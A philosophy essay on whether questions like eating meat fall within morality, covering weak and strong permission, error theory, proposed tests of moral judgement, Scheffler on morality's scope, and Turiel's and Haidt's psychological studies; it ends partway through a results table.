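Whether Tom's denial amounts to a permission also depends on what "permitted" means. The Finnish logician Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished two senses of the word. A code weakly permits an act if it does not forbid it, and strongly permits the act if it has a rule allowing it.

Suppose a library reading room has three rules:

1. Readers must not write in the books.
2. Readers must return books to the desk.
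3. Readers may bring water.

A reader takes out her phone to photograph a page. No rule forbids this, so the code weakly permits it. But the code does not strongly permit it, because no rule says she may do it, whereas a rule does say she may have the bottle of water on her desk. If the man beside her dislikes phones and holds his hand in front of the lens, the code weakly permits that too.

In *Normative Systems* (1971), the Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin called a case of this kind a normative gap, meaning a case that a system of rules doesn't settle. Lawyers sometimes deny that gaps exist, on the grounds that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Alchourrón and Bulygin replied that this principle is either trivial or, for some codes, false. If "permitted" is used in the weak sense, to mean only "not forbidden", the principle is true of every code but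 doesn't help the reader. In the strong sense, an act is permitted only if some rule allows it, so the principle is false in the reading room, where no rule forbids or allows photographs.

The librarian can make it true by adding a fourth rule, "Readers may do anything that these rules do not forbid." This is a closure rule, which settles every case the other rules leave open, so the reader now has a rule that allows her photograph. But the librarian could instead have added "Readers must not do anything that these rules do not mention", which would have forbidden her photograph. Since the three original rules are compatible with either addition, they did not by themselves permit the photograph in the strong sense.

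Most people would expect the permissive rule. Hamer (2026), in *Permissibility and Justifying Reasons in the Formal Objection to Moral Error Theory*, notes that many legal systems allow whatever they do not prohibit, and that few prohibit whatever they do not allow. He suspects that people treat permission as the default partly because they live in a liberal society. For beliefs, the opposite default seems natural, since we tend to think that a person should not believe something without any reason.

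The difference is clearest when the librarian adds a ban later. If he adds "No water" to the three original rules, he contradicts the third and has to withdraw one or the other, whereas "No photographs" contradicts none of them. With the permissive closure rule in force, a ban on photographs forbids something that was permitted before, and a reader who relied on that permission can fairly complain that the rules have changed. But the new list is still consistent, because the closure rule permits only what the other rules do not forbid.

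Tom's morality may contain its own closure rule. Many people believe that we may do anything that wrongs nobody. If Tom believes this and also thinks that eating meat wrongs nobody, he must agree with Eric that we may eat meat. He would also have to stop saying that no moral standard applies to what people eat, because this principle does. If he has no such principle, his morality only weakly permits eating meat, and he and Eric still differ. Tom has probably never considered whether he holds the principle, and asking him only whether eating meat is wrong would not settle whether he does.

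### If nothing is wrong, is everything permitted?

Error theorists face this problem about every act. As Tully explains, they hold that it is false that abusing children for fun is wrong, and also false that it is right. If nothing is wrong, everything seems to be permitted. But "permitted" also looks like a moral word, and if it is, error theorists must say that nothing is permitted either.

Some critics think that this makes the theory contradict itself. Streumer and Wodak (2021), in *Why formal objections to the error theory fail*, set out the objection before replying to it:

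1. According to the error theory, "Lying is impermissible" is false, because nothing has the property of being impermissible.
2. By the law of excluded middle, for any statement, either it or its negation holds. So lying is not impermissible.
3. Every act is either permissible or impermissible. So lying is permissible.
4. But "Lying is permissible" also ascribes a moral property, so according to the error theory it is false.

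Error theorists can avoid part of the trouble by stating their theory carefully. Finlay (2008), in *The Error in the Error Theory*, observes that the theory makes only "atomic" moral claims false, along with any claims that imply them. An atomic claim simply applies a moral predicate to something. "Theft is not morally wrong" can therefore be true. Lillehammer, in *A Distinction Without a Difference*, credits the philosopher Charles Pigden with showing why this restriction matters. The restriction allows error theorists to accept the second step, but they still need an answer to the third.

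Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's definition of moral nihilism suggests one answer. He does not hold the view, though he thinks nobody can refute it, and he defines it as the claim that there are no moral obligations. A nihilist of this kind denies that lying is forbidden and can accept that it is permitted, as long as "permitted" means only "not forbidden". Sinnott-Armstrong also calls nihilism a substantive moral claim rather than a claim about morality from outside. His nihilist therefore avoids the contradiction but does not claim to be neutral, which gives Dworkin much of what he wanted.

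Pigden and Jonas Olson, another error theorist, reject the third step. They think that lying is neither permissible nor impermissible. On Streumer and Wodak's description of this reply, a person who says "Lying is not impermissible" usually conveys that lying is permissible, but her words do not entail it. Similarly, someone who says that some of the guests have left suggests that others are still there, but she can add without contradiction that they have all gone. An error theorist can cancel the suggestion that lying is permissible by adding that it is not permissible either.

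Streumer and Wodak defend this reply with an analogy. Some communities used to sort objects into the spiritually pure and the spiritually impure. If such a community believed that every object was one or the other, it could have used the same four steps against anyone who denied that these properties exist. It could have argued that a house that is not impure must be pure, so purity exists after all. This would not have proved that houses have spiritual properties. Streumer and Wodak conclude that "everything is either pure or impure" is not a truth of logic, and that "every act is either permissible or impermissible" is likewise not a truth of logic but a very general moral claim. They add that "im-" often means more than "not". A stone is neither mortal nor immortal, and the number 157 is neither permissible nor impermissible.

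Tiefensee and Wheeler, in *Why formal objections to the error theory are sound*, reply that such examples prove little. "Implausible" does mean "not plausible". And even if "Iron is transitive" and "Iron is intransitive" are both false, it does not follow that "sneeze", which is a verb, can be neither. Neither word in a pair may apply to the wrong kind of thing, but lying is an act, and acts are the kind of thing that can be permissible or impermissible. Tom therefore cannot defend his view of eating by comparing eating to a number, which is neither permissible nor impermissible. He needs to explain why eating, unlike most other acts, has no moral status.

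Other error theorists reject the second step. They say that moral judgements presuppose moral properties, so if there are none, neither a judgement nor its negation is true or false. The usual comparison is with "The present king of France is bald", which seems neither true nor false, even when we insert "not". Streumer and Wodak think this comparison fails because there is no king to describe, whereas lies do exist. They prefer to compare "Lying is impermissible" with "Barack Obama has supernatural powers". Since Obama exists but supernatural powers do not, it is natural to call that sentence false and its negation true.

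Hamer thinks that error theorists can keep both the law of excluded middle and the rule that every act is permissible or impermissible, provided they distinguish weak from strong permission. He defines the two senses in terms of reasons rather than rules. Killing in self-defence is strongly permissible, on the ordinary view, because a reason justifies an act that would otherwise be wrong. Pouring a cup of coffee is weakly permissible because there is no reason against it. Weak permissibility pairs with strong impermissibility, which means that a moral reason forbids the act. Every act is then one or the other, and error theorists can say that every act is weakly permissible without ascribing a moral property to any of them. Hamer compares this to calling the universe godless, which does not ascribe a supernatural property to it.

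Hamer allows both permission and prohibition to be defined as the mere absence of something, which answers the worry that defining only permission this way is arbitrary. He calls an act weakly impermissible if no moral reason justifies it. Error theorists think there are no moral reasons, so they can also say that every act is weakly impermissible. So if nothing is wrong, everything is permitted, but only in a sense in which everything is also impermissible. The error theory doesn't justify a murderer's crime, and it rules out only moral objections to it.

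This seems the best answer to the original puzzle, though it does not meet every formal objection. Tiefensee and Wheeler ask how "obligatory" and "permissible" can differ in meaning if, as error theorists hold, no act could ever be either. On one proposal they discuss, an act is obligatory if it occurs in every morally good possible situation. "Lying is obligatory" would then be false only if there were a good situation without lying. Error theorists believe that there are no good situations, so by the usual rules of logic the sentence would be true, and so would the same claim about every other act. Tiefensee and Wheeler do not claim that the problem is insoluble, but they ask error theorists for a theory of meaning that solves it. They think it is not enough to say that the view seems conceivable. Frege's assumptions about sets seemed consistent to him until Russell derived a contradiction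 from them.

Even a complete solution would not answer Dworkin, who, as Streumer and Wodak note, can still object that "Lying is not impermissible" has moral implications, whether or not it entails that lying is permissible. But error theorists' responses to those implications are less predictable than Dworkin suggests. According to a review of Olson's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Olson advises error theorists to keep making moral assertions, and even holding moral beliefs, in everyday life, and to save their scepticism for places like the seminar room. He thinks moral beliefs help people resist temptation. An error theorist who followed this advice might campaign alongside Ruth.

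### Interference, justification, regret and revision

Suppose a flatmate who agrees with Jane throws away the sausages that Tom and Eric have bought. Both men can complain that she had no right to touch their food. Tom thinks eating meat is not a moral matter, but he doesn't think the same of theft, so he can object as firmly as Eric. He can also oppose a law against meat on the same grounds as he would oppose a law against coffee. An error theorist could dislike losing his sausages and call the police, but he could not truthfully say that the flatmate had wronged him.

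Tom and Eric differ more when someone asks them to justify themselves. Eric has to say why the suffering of pigs does not make it wrong to eat them, perhaps by arguing that good farms cause little of it. Tom has to say why the suffering has no moral bearing at all, which is harder to defend. They would also give different advice. If Eric's niece asked him whether it would be all right to eat some ham, he could say yes. Tom could only tell her that this was not a moral question, and talk about whether she liked ham. Lillehammer thinks good moral advice plainly exists, and he counts this against any theory on which all moral claims are false. That objection does not apply to Tom, who can still give moral advice about lying or stealing.

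Eric can believe that he may eat meat and still regret the pig's death, because a permitted act can have something morally bad about it. If he passes a lorry full of pigs on the motorway, he may decide to eat less bacon. Tom may feel a pang at the same sight, but as long as he keeps his view he has to treat the pang as squeamishness, like a dislike of seeing blood.

If Eric and Tom both come to agree with Jane, Eric will have to withdraw his claim that eating meat is permitted. Tom never made that claim, just as the reading room had not permitted photographs before anyone thought about them. But the room's three rules did not cover photographs, whereas Tom did claim that no moral standard applied to eating meat, and he will have to withdraw that claim. Only Nora, who has never considered the question, could accept Jane's verdict without withdrawing anything.

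## Where philosophers draw the boundary of morality

Tom and Jane could settle whether her judgement about meat is a moral one if they had a test for moral judgements. English-speaking philosophers spent much of the 1950s looking for such a test. Alasdair MacIntyre wrote in 1957 that his colleagues had made it their central task to list the distinctive features of moral utterances. *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality* (Stich 2019) follows the search from 1952 to about 1990. The philosophers wanted to know, for instance, whether the rules for queueing at a bus stop or dressing for a funeral belong to morality or only to etiquette. They also wanted to know whether a society's whole code counts as a morality. John Ladd's 1957 study of the Navajo described a largely egoistic set of rules, and if such a set is not a morality, perhaps not every human society has one.

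Philosophers have proposed some formal tests for whether a judgement is moral. These depend on how a person holds or uses the judgement, which can be about anything. Other tests require a moral judgement to have a certain content, such as a concern for people's welfare.

### Tests of form

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare proposed the two formal tests that drew the most discussion. He held that a moral judgement must be universalizable, meaning that the rule behind it picks people out by general descriptions and never by name. A rule for people with four left-handed grandparents would qualify, however few they are, but a rule that gives special rights to Napoleon would not. He also held that it must be prescriptive, meaning that anyone who accepts "One ought to do X" must also accept "Let me do X", and so must do X when the occasion arises.

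Lemasters, in *Hare on Universalizability*, sets out the example Hare used to show the two requirements working together. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. The argument then runs as follows:

1. B says, "I ought to put A in prison, because he will not pay me."
2. Since the judgement is universalizable, B must accept that anyone in his position ought to imprison his debtor.
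3. C is in that position towards B, so B must accept that C ought to imprison him.
4. Since the judgement is prescriptive, B must also accept "Let C put me in prison."
5. B cannot sincerely accept that, so he has to give up his original judgement.

It makes no difference whether C exists or would really send B to prison, because B has to say what he now thinks about the imagined case. Hare admitted that a fanatic could escape the argument by accepting that he should go to prison himself. B could also call imprisoning A morally indifferent, or decline to make any moral judgement. These replies are close to Eric's and Tom's, and Hare granted that logic cannot force anyone to judge morally. But if B condemns other creditors for jailing their debtors, he has to say what makes his own case different. Similarly, if Tom is horrified by people who eat dogs, he has to explain to Jane how pigs are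 different.

Universalizability alone does not distinguish moral judgements from others. Hare thought every judgement with descriptive meaning was universalizable, so that someone who calls one tomato red must say the same of any tomato exactly like it. Requiring prescriptivity as well is still not enough, because advice to build bookcases with nails applies to all builders and guides action, but is not moral advice.

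MacIntyre complained that Hare's tests were too narrow. He borrowed a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young Frenchman during the Second World War must choose between joining de Gaulle's forces and staying with his mother. The young man might decide to go and still think that someone else in his situation could stay without blame. A pacifist might say, "I ought not to fight, but I cannot condemn responsible people who do." He might have moral grounds for refusing to tell others what they ought to do. MacIntyre thought that Hare could deny that such judgements were moral only by restricting the word "moral" arbitrarily. In his view, universalizability was part of a liberal morality, in which everyone is judged by the same standard, and Hare had mistaken it for part of the logic of all morality.

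The philosopher Don Locke replied that thinking an act wrong is different from blaming the person who does it. The young man may think his friend Louis would be wrong to stay at home, yet understand the choice and not blame him. This deals with some of MacIntyre's cases, but the pacifist may mean that soldiers with sincere convictions do nothing wrong. Locke answered that if a sincere conviction is itself a reason, the pacifist and the soldier have different reasons, so Hare's test allows their duties to differ. But if any difference between people can count as relevant, the test excludes almost nothing. Lemasters quotes Locke's own verdict that the thesis seems to collapse into the "shattering triviality" that cases are alike unless they are different.

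MacIntyre's other counterexample was Captain Oates, who walked to his death in the Antarctic snow to give his companions a better chance of surviving. People admire Oates on moral grounds, but MacIntyre denied that it makes sense to say Oates did what he ought to have done. Someone who praises Oates does not have to accept "Let me do the same". Hare could limit his test to judgements about what people ought to do, but the test would then leave out much of moral thought.

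William Frankena's *MacIntyre On Defining Morality* examined another part of MacIntyre's case and found in it an adaptation of G. E. Moore's argument against definitions of "good". Moore argued that we can always sensibly ask whether something that fits such a definition really is good. Frankena pointed out that MacIntyre's version, if it worked, would count against every definition of "moral", not only Hare's. That is a fair reason to distrust the general argument, but it does not answer MacIntyre's examples of the pacifist and Captain Oates.

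Neil Cooper and Paul Taylor defended the view that people treat their moral principles as overriding. The Christmas guest appears to be a counterexample, and religion may provide another. A devout man might put a ritual above everything else in his life without thinking of it as part of morality.

Other writers looked at what happens when somebody breaks a rule. Cooper mentioned the reproach of one's neighbours, and T. L. S. Sprigge mentioned ostracism and the wrongdoer's own guilt. But bad table manners also draw disapproval and may leave the offender ashamed, so such reactions are not enough to make a rule moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a test based on punishment would need a further condition to separate morality from criminal law. Reproach is not necessary either. The first person in a slave-owning town to think slavery wrong is making a moral judgement,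 though none of the neighbours would reproach a slave-owner.

One proposal on Stich's list holds that if two people share all their factual beliefs and still disagree, at least one of them is not expressing a moral judgement. Many apparent disagreements over the answer to a moral question would then not count as moral disagreements. For example, a researcher who discards an embryo and a critic who objects may agree about every fact of embryology. On this proposal, at least one of them is not making a moral judgement, but the case doesn't show which.

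### Tests of content

Philippa Foot objected in the late 1950s that nobody can turn a rule into a moral principle just by taking a certain attitude to it. Suppose a man says people ought to clasp their hands three times an hour, applies this to everyone and never fails to do it himself. Without an explanation, we would not know what he meant by calling it a moral duty. Foot thought the explanation would have to connect hand-clasping with human good or harm.

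Stephen Toulmin argued in 1950 that a concern for the harmony of society is part of the meaning of "moral". One difficulty is that many plainly non-moral rules also help people live together, such as the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Some moralities also do the opposite, such as codes of honour that keep families killing each other for generations. A defender of Toulmin could say that, just as a diseased heart is still a heart, such a code is still a morality but performs its function badly.

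Kurt Baier (1958) required moral rules to be "for the good of everyone alike". This excludes any code that puts the interests of one nation or family first. By this standard, oddly, a fanatic who thinks he has a duty to persecute outsiders is not making a moral judgement, even a false one.

Frankena's own condition was weaker. He held that a morality must take into account how a person's actions affect at least some other people, from those people's point of view and not as a means to the agent's own interest or aesthetic enjoyment. Stich notes that this includes "Nazi ethics", which told Germans to consider other Germans, but excludes pure egoism, pure aestheticism and pure religion. By this condition, Nietzsche was not proposing a morality, on some readings of him. The condition also makes it hard to count as moral a castaway's belief that it would be wrong to let his mind go to ruin, since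 there is nobody else on the island to consider.

The man who thinks it immoral for adults to wear shorts does well on the formal tests. But the tests of content imply that his conviction is not a moral one unless he believes shorts do some harm.

### Jane's judgement under each test

Suppose Jane thinks it is wrong for anyone who has other food available to eat meat, and she buys none herself. Last winter she ate her grandmother's meat stew because refusing would have been bad manners. She felt guilty, though she still believes she was right to put manners first. Nobody in her town reproaches anyone for eating meat. The tests classify her judgement about eating meat as follows.

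| Test | Is her judgement moral? |
|---|---|
| Universalizable (Hare) | Yes. She applies it to anyone in the same circumstances. |
| Prescriptive (Hare) | Yes, if the stew was an exception her principle allows. |
| Overriding (Cooper, Taylor) | No. She let good manners outweigh it. |
| Backed by the neighbours' reproach (Cooper) | No. |
| Backed by guilt (Sprigge) | Yes. |
| Connected with human good or harm (Foot) | Doubtful. The harm she has in mind is to pigs. |
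| Concerned with social harmony (Toulmin) | No. Her neighbours get on well whatever they eat. |
| For the good of everyone alike (Baier) | Only if "everyone" includes pigs. |
| Considers others from their own point of view (Frankena) | Only if "others" includes pigs. |

The formal tests depend on facts about Jane, so they cannot show whether eating meat is a moral question for everybody. If her brother avoids meat because of his cholesterol, and thinks that people with high cholesterol ought to do the same, his judgement may be merely prudential. By these tests, Tom could be right that he has no moral view about meat but wrong to deny that Jane has one.

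Baier's and Frankena's tests do depend on what the question is about. But no one can use them to classify Jane's judgement without first deciding whether pigs count, which is what she and Tom disagree about.

### Reporting the word and reforming it

Hare thought the only evidence for a definition of "moral judgement" was how people use the words, so it counted against a definition if it excluded something English speakers would ordinarily call a moral judgement. Frankena thought a philosopher could also propose a better concept than the one people have. He compared this to defining "scientific judgement" in the course of rethinking science. He called such a project normative, and Taylor, John Rawls and G. H. von Wright took similar views.

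The two projects need different arguments. We can refute a report of usage by showing that people speak otherwise, as MacIntyre tried to do with his pacifist, but that would not refute a proposal to change usage. Frankena could admit that some people call pure egoism a morality and still recommend that they stop, if the narrower concept would be more useful. We would then have to ask what the narrower concept is useful for, and whether it leaves out anything that matters.

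Defining morality by its content is misleading when someone presents a proposed new meaning as a description of how people already use the word. Suppose Jane thinks eating pork is a moral matter, and Tom tells her it isn't because a dictionary defines morality as the rules by which human beings treat one another. That definition supports Tom, but one that said "sentient beings" would support Jane. Neither definition shows whether a pig's pain gives anyone a reason to stop eating pork. Jane can accept Tom's use of "moral" and still ask him whether there is such a reason.

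If Tom instead recommends that people use the word "moral" only for dealings between humans, Jane can ask why. He will probably answer that only human interests matter enough to count as moral. That is itself a moral claim, so he will have to give a moral argument for it. A content test can be a reasonable conclusion of that argument but not a substitute for it.

The formal tests are less open to this abuse because they don't restrict the content of opponents' moral views. But they are not wholly neutral if MacIntyre was right that Hare built a liberal idea of impartiality into the word "moral".

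### Whether there is a boundary to find

None of the proposed tests won general agreement, and by the 1990s philosophers had largely stopped proposing them. Stich suspects that they had run out of promising ideas. He doubts that philosophers could successfully describe how people use the word "moral" even with a more flexible account of concepts that does not require necessary and sufficient conditions. Some evidence suggests that people of different religions and cultures classify different judgements as moral. If so, a philosopher who analyses "our" concept of morality has to say who "we" are, and why our concept should decide whether the Navajo have a moral code.

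Stich thinks the best hope of drawing the boundary is to treat moral judgement as a natural kind, like gold or water. People once mistook fool's gold for gold because the two look alike. Chemists found out what typical samples of gold have in common and used this to classify doubtful samples, whatever people had called them. Psychologists might similarly start with judgements that nearly everyone calls moral, look for a cluster of properties that psychological laws hold together, and use the cluster to classify other judgements. Stich interprets the psychologist Elliot Turiel's work this way because Turiel used universalizability and independence from authority to identify moral judgements in experiments with children. Stich argues that later experiments show that the properties in Turiel's cluster can occur separately.

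The philosopher Victor Kumar (2015) has proposed a different cluster. As Stich reports it, people who think of an act as morally wrong tend to think of its wrongness as

- serious;
- general, so that the act would be wrong in other places and at other times;
- independent of authority, so that no official could make it acceptable;
- objective, so that if two people disagree about it, at least one of them is mistaken.

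Kumar claims only that the four features usually occur together and reinforce one another, so an odd case, such as a moral wrong that hardly anyone thinks serious, would not refute him. His account also does not require people to justify their moral judgements by appeal to harm, so it can allow that the man who hates shorts is making a moral judgement.

Stich objects that when he wrote, no study had tested people for all four features together, and the evidence on whether ordinary people think morality is objective was mixed. He also doubts that moral wrongs are usually more serious than breaches of convention. He would bet that most people think it worse to turn up naked at one's grandmother's funeral than to steal an eraser. If Kumar replies that this is an exception, Stich asks how anyone could count the cases, since nobody has recorded most actual offences and the number of possible ones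 is unlimited. This last objection seems too strong, because psychologists could draw up a broad sample of offences and see how people rate them, much as a botanist can say that oaks usually outlive birches without inspecting every tree. But the lack of evidence is still a weakness in Kumar's case.

Stich concludes that nobody has yet found a well-motivated boundary between moral and non-moral judgements. He expects psychologists to find that the word "moral" covers several natural kinds, after which they and philosophers may stop using it. He argues that if every attempt to draw the boundary fails, there will be no fact of the matter in disputes that depend on it. One such dispute, between the psychologists Turiel and Jonathan Haidt, is over whether rules about clothing and forms of address are moral. Much other work could continue, because people who agree on some clear examples of moral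 judgement can study those without knowing where the boundary lies.

Stich says it is too early to be confident in this prediction, which concerns the judgements people actually make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws an analogy with food. The things people regard as food have little in common, since people eat some things that do not nourish them and refuse many that would, but there could still be a good theory of what it would be rational to eat. Similarly, the codes that societies call moral might have nothing in common that would satisfy a psychologist, but there might still be one code that all rational people would accept.

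If Stich is right, Tom has no better claim than Jane to be correct about whether eating meat is a moral question. That would weaken his argument more than hers, because he relied on the boundary of morality to dismiss what she said about pigs, while she can make her case without mentioning it.

### Four questions about the reach of morality

People who agree on what moral assessment is could still disagree about how much of life it covers. That disagreement often arises from a worry that morality is too demanding. Raz traces the worry to utilitarianism in *Human Morality*, a review of Samuel Scheffler's book of the same name. If it is wrong to act in my own interest whenever I could do more good for others, I may hardly ever be free to act in my own interest.

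Scheffler (1992) separates four questions that people run together when they resist such a theory. Take a woman who spends £60 on a concert ticket when the money would do more good as a gift to a clinic. She could defend herself in any of these ways:

- *Content.* Morality does not demand that much, so she may buy the ticket.
- *Scope.* Moral judgement does not apply to how people spend their free evenings.
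- *Authority.* It was wrong to buy the ticket, but it can be reasonable to do what is wrong.
- *Deliberative role.* Nobody should have to think about morality every time they want to hear some music.

Only the defence about scope resembles Tom's position, and Scheffler rejects it. He thinks morality is pervasive, meaning that every voluntary human action is in principle open to moral assessment. He also thinks its demands are moderate, so he would probably let the woman keep her ticket. In *Two Ways of Limiting Moral Demands*, Naegeli describes this kind of remedy as setting limits "within morality", by restricting what people can be obligated to do. On authority, Scheffler doubts that the final moral verdict on an act always prevails over every other consideration, but he leaves the matter open.

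The words "in principle" matter in the claim about scope because an act that is ordinarily harmless can be wrong in some circumstances. Raz's example is taking a sip from the mug of coffee in front of him. Ordinarily this is unobjectionable, but the mug might belong to a colleague, or he might have promised a doctor to give up coffee before an operation for which other people have made sacrifices. We can find circumstances like these for any voluntary act. Someone who wants to exempt sips of coffee from moral assessment must therefore exempt only the harmless ones, and has to assess a sip to know that it is harmless. Similarly, if the woman had paid for the concert ticket with money from her son's school fund, nobody would accept that free evenings lie outside morality.

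### The man who saves his wife

Bernard Williams, a British philosopher who distrusted moral theory, discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A moral theorist might defend his saving her by saying that it is permissible in such situations. Williams thought that a husband who needed this idea in order to act would have "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the thought of her would be enough. One could conclude that morality does not apply to the rescue, and that insisting it does intrudes on love.

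Scheffler replies that, on this reading, Williams's argument implausibly assumes that if we call an act permissible, we must also hold that the agent should be moved at least partly by the thought that it is permissible. But we can judge what the man does without telling him what to think while he does it. A doctor can say that a child's diet is healthy without wanting the child to think about vitamins at every meal.

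Moral considerations can affect a person who is not thinking about them. Raz quotes Scheffler's description of the least explicit way this happens. The man acts only because his wife is drowning, but he would not have done so if he had believed it wrong. He would also have stopped if he had noticed something that seemed to count against what he was doing, unless further thought gave him a reason to discount it. For example, if the quickest way to his wife lay straight over another swimmer, he would have steered around them.

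Morality can therefore cover everything a person does and seldom enter her thoughts. Raz agrees with this answer but does not think it goes far enough. He asks about acts that are duties, not merely permissible. Suppose that parents have a duty to encourage their children's love of music, and that one couple does so from delight, without wondering whether they have to. If morality required them to act from a sense of duty, it would still interfere with family life. The claim about morality's scope does not imply this requirement, but a defender of Scheffler needs an account of duty on which the couple are not at fault.

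Nora could also satisfy both of Scheffler's conditions rather easily. If someone described a pig farm to her, she might take the matter seriously and stop eating pork until she had thought it through. That would be enough, even though she has never noticed on her own anything about pigs that could make her stop. The conditions mostly concern how a person responds to a moral consideration once she is aware of it, not how good she must be at noticing one.

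### Whether morality speaks to everything

French (1979), in *The Scope of Morality*, defends a much narrower view. He argues that morality concerns everyone, but not at all times, and that we trivialize it if we think it bears on everything we do. He regards moral concepts as human creations that serve particular purposes, such as developing virtue in a community. If he is right, we need not expect them to apply everywhere.

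French's complaint is partly right. A man who announces that he was morally permitted to tie his left shoe before his right makes morality look silly. But his remark is silly because it is not worth making, and it may still be true. Similarly, a court can have jurisdiction over every sale in a town without being trivial, even if very few sales ever come before it. French would have a better case against someone who thought we should always be passing moral judgement, but Scheffler does not think that.

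French's complaint applies more directly to Haldane (2011), who thinks, in *Is Every Action Morally Significant?*, that every human action is morally significant, not just that it may be. Haldane adds that this implies nothing about how demanding morality is. He holds that all reasons for action ultimately concern promoting or protecting the human good, and that their strength depends on how much, how directly and how soon they bear on it. On this view, the order in which a man ties his shoes would matter very little, and pulling a child out of a river would matter a great deal. Haldane can therefore deny that putting both on the same scale trivializes the rescue.

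Haldane also suggests that the search for a test failed because the moral part of conduct is everywhere, which makes it hard to identify. Some sceptics say instead that conduct has no identifiably moral part, so there is no special account to give of morality. Like Haldane, Iris Murdoch and Cora Diamond reject the idea of morality as a separate department of life. But someone who agrees with Haldane has to say what was right in Frankena's contrast between a bad bookcase and a moral offence. He can say that a sagging shelf usually does people little harm, but that makes the difference one of degree, and many people think it is a difference in kind.

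### What Tom can still mean

If Scheffler is right about scope, most people who say that a voluntary act is "not a moral matter" can only mean that it is permitted. Tom chooses to eat steak, so his choice is open to moral assessment. He has considered Jane's objection and believes that no moral reason counts against eating it. If nothing counts against it, he may do it. This permission differs from the one in the library reading room, where the rules didn't mention photographs because nobody had thought of them. Tom has thought about meat and found no objection, so he has reached the same verdict as Eric, that eating it is permitted.

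A few denials are compatible with what Scheffler says about scope. Hayek could accept all of it and still deny that the pattern of incomes is just or unjust, because he thinks nobody chose the pattern. Someone who believes a question has no determinate answer can allow moral assessment but expect it to reach no verdict. An error theorist can agree that people may morally assess any act, but deny that any resulting judgement that ascribes a moral property is true.

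Tom may also have had one of Scheffler's other questions in mind. If he means that people should be able to enjoy their dinner without examining their consciences, he is talking about morality's role in deliberation, and many people who share Jane's verdict would sympathize. If he means that he will go on eating steak even if it is wrong, he is talking about morality's authority and has not denied that eating steak is wrong. Jane can find out which he means by asking whether he would say the same about a dinner everyone agreed was wrong to eat.

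Even if Tom has to accept Eric's verdict, he keeps his own reason for it, that the suffering of pigs does not count. To avoid the verdict, he would have to reject pervasiveness and explain why eating is beyond moral assessment. He could borrow French's idea that moral concepts serve a community and add that pigs do not belong to it, but Jane would then ask why only members count.

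## How people classify questions as moral or not

Few people who call a question moral or not moral could say what they mean by "moral". Psychologists have looked for ways to learn how people classify questions without asking for a definition. Some pollsters include "not a moral issue" among the possible answers.

### Turiel's task

The American psychologist Elliot Turiel devised the most influential method in the 1970s to test whether young children see all rules in the same way, as Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg had thought. On Kohlberg's account, a four-year-old thinks that hitting is wrong because people who hit get punished, and would think that wearing pyjamas to school is wrong for the same reason. Turiel suspected that children of that age already distinguish the two kinds of rule.

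In his task, the experimenter tells a child a short story, for example about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing because she wants to use it. The experimenter then asks questions such as these:

1. Was it wrong to push him?
2. Would it still be wrong if the school had no rule against pushing, or if the head teacher allowed it?
3. Would it be wrong at another school, or in another country?
4. Why is it wrong?

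Under Turiel's scoring, a child who answers yes to the first three questions has made a moral judgement, while one who says that the act was wrong, but would not be wrong elsewhere or without the rule, has made a judgement about convention. Turiel also predicted that children would explain moral wrongs by pointing to harm, injustice or someone's rights, and breaches of convention by pointing to custom, authority, good order or the risk of punishment.

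According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the results overwhelmingly matched Turiel's predictions. By their fourth birthday, and often earlier, most children said that hitting and stealing would be wrong whatever the teacher said, but that chewing gum in class was wrong only if a rule forbade it. Piaget and Kohlberg had underestimated children this young. Researchers later found the same pattern in several countries and religions, and among autistic children.

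The experiments show that children treat some rules differently from others. Showing that the difference is between moral and non-moral rules requires a further argument, because Turiel borrowed his criteria from philosophers who never agreed on them. Some judgements also fit neither pattern. Orthodox Jewish children said that no authority could cancel certain religious rules, but did not think the rules applied everywhere.

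Turiel's task is also limited to classifying acts that a person already thinks are wrong, and this limitation matters more for Tom and Eric. Jane would answer yes to the first three questions about eating meat and give the pig's suffering as her reason. Eric and Tom would both answer no to the first question, so the interviewer would have nothing more to ask them.

Turiel and his collaborators, known as social domain theorists, do have a category that would suit Tom. They say that people place some matters in a personal domain, meaning that they regard those matters as their own business and not open to regulation by others. An interviewer could ask Tom whether anyone else has the right to regulate what he eats. But Eric might also say that nobody does, so this question would not distinguish him from Tom either.

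### Offences without a victim

In the 1980s, Richard Shweder and his colleagues tested Turiel's ideas on orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, and on Christians and Jews in Chicago. In one of their stories, a man has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. In another, a widow eats fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either. The Hindus thought both were serious wrongs, and they answered questions similar to Turiel's in the way that marks a moral judgement. They treated hardly anything as mere convention. Shweder concluded that in some societies morality extends well beyond harm, justice and rights.

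Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the two groups might have the same morality and different beliefs about the world. The Hindus believed that if the son ate chicken, his father's soul would not receive salvation. They also believed that fish would arouse the widow sexually and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. Anyone who believes these things can see a victim in both stories. If this reply is right, the Hindus and the Americans have a factual disagreement about the widow, as the gardener and his critic might about whether ants feel pain.

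To answer this reply, researchers needed stories in which the people they interviewed saw no victim. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, wrote five. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. A son breaks a promise to his dying mother that he would visit her grave every week. A family eats its dog after a car has killed it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks it and eats it. (The researchers told this last story only to adults.)

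The researchers interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre, which is fairly rich, and Recife, which is poorer and less westernized. Half were adults and half were children aged 10 to 12, and in each city half came from a richer social class and half from a poorer one. After each story, the interviewer asked whether the act was wrong and why, whether it hurt anyone, and whether it would bother the person to see it. To find out whether people took what the researchers called a moralizing stance, the interviewer also asked whether somebody should stop or punish the act. The interviewer then described two countries, one where people often did it and one where they never did, and asked whether both customs were all right.

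The table gives the percentage of cases in which adults said that one of the two customs was wrong. The second column leaves out cases in which the person saw harm in the story or would not have been bothered by it.

| Adults | All cases | Harmless but bothersome cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 70 | 76 |
| Recife, university students | 26 | 33 |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 64 | 79 |
| Porto Alegre, university students | 29 | 28 |
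| Philadelphia, poorer | 63 | 60 |
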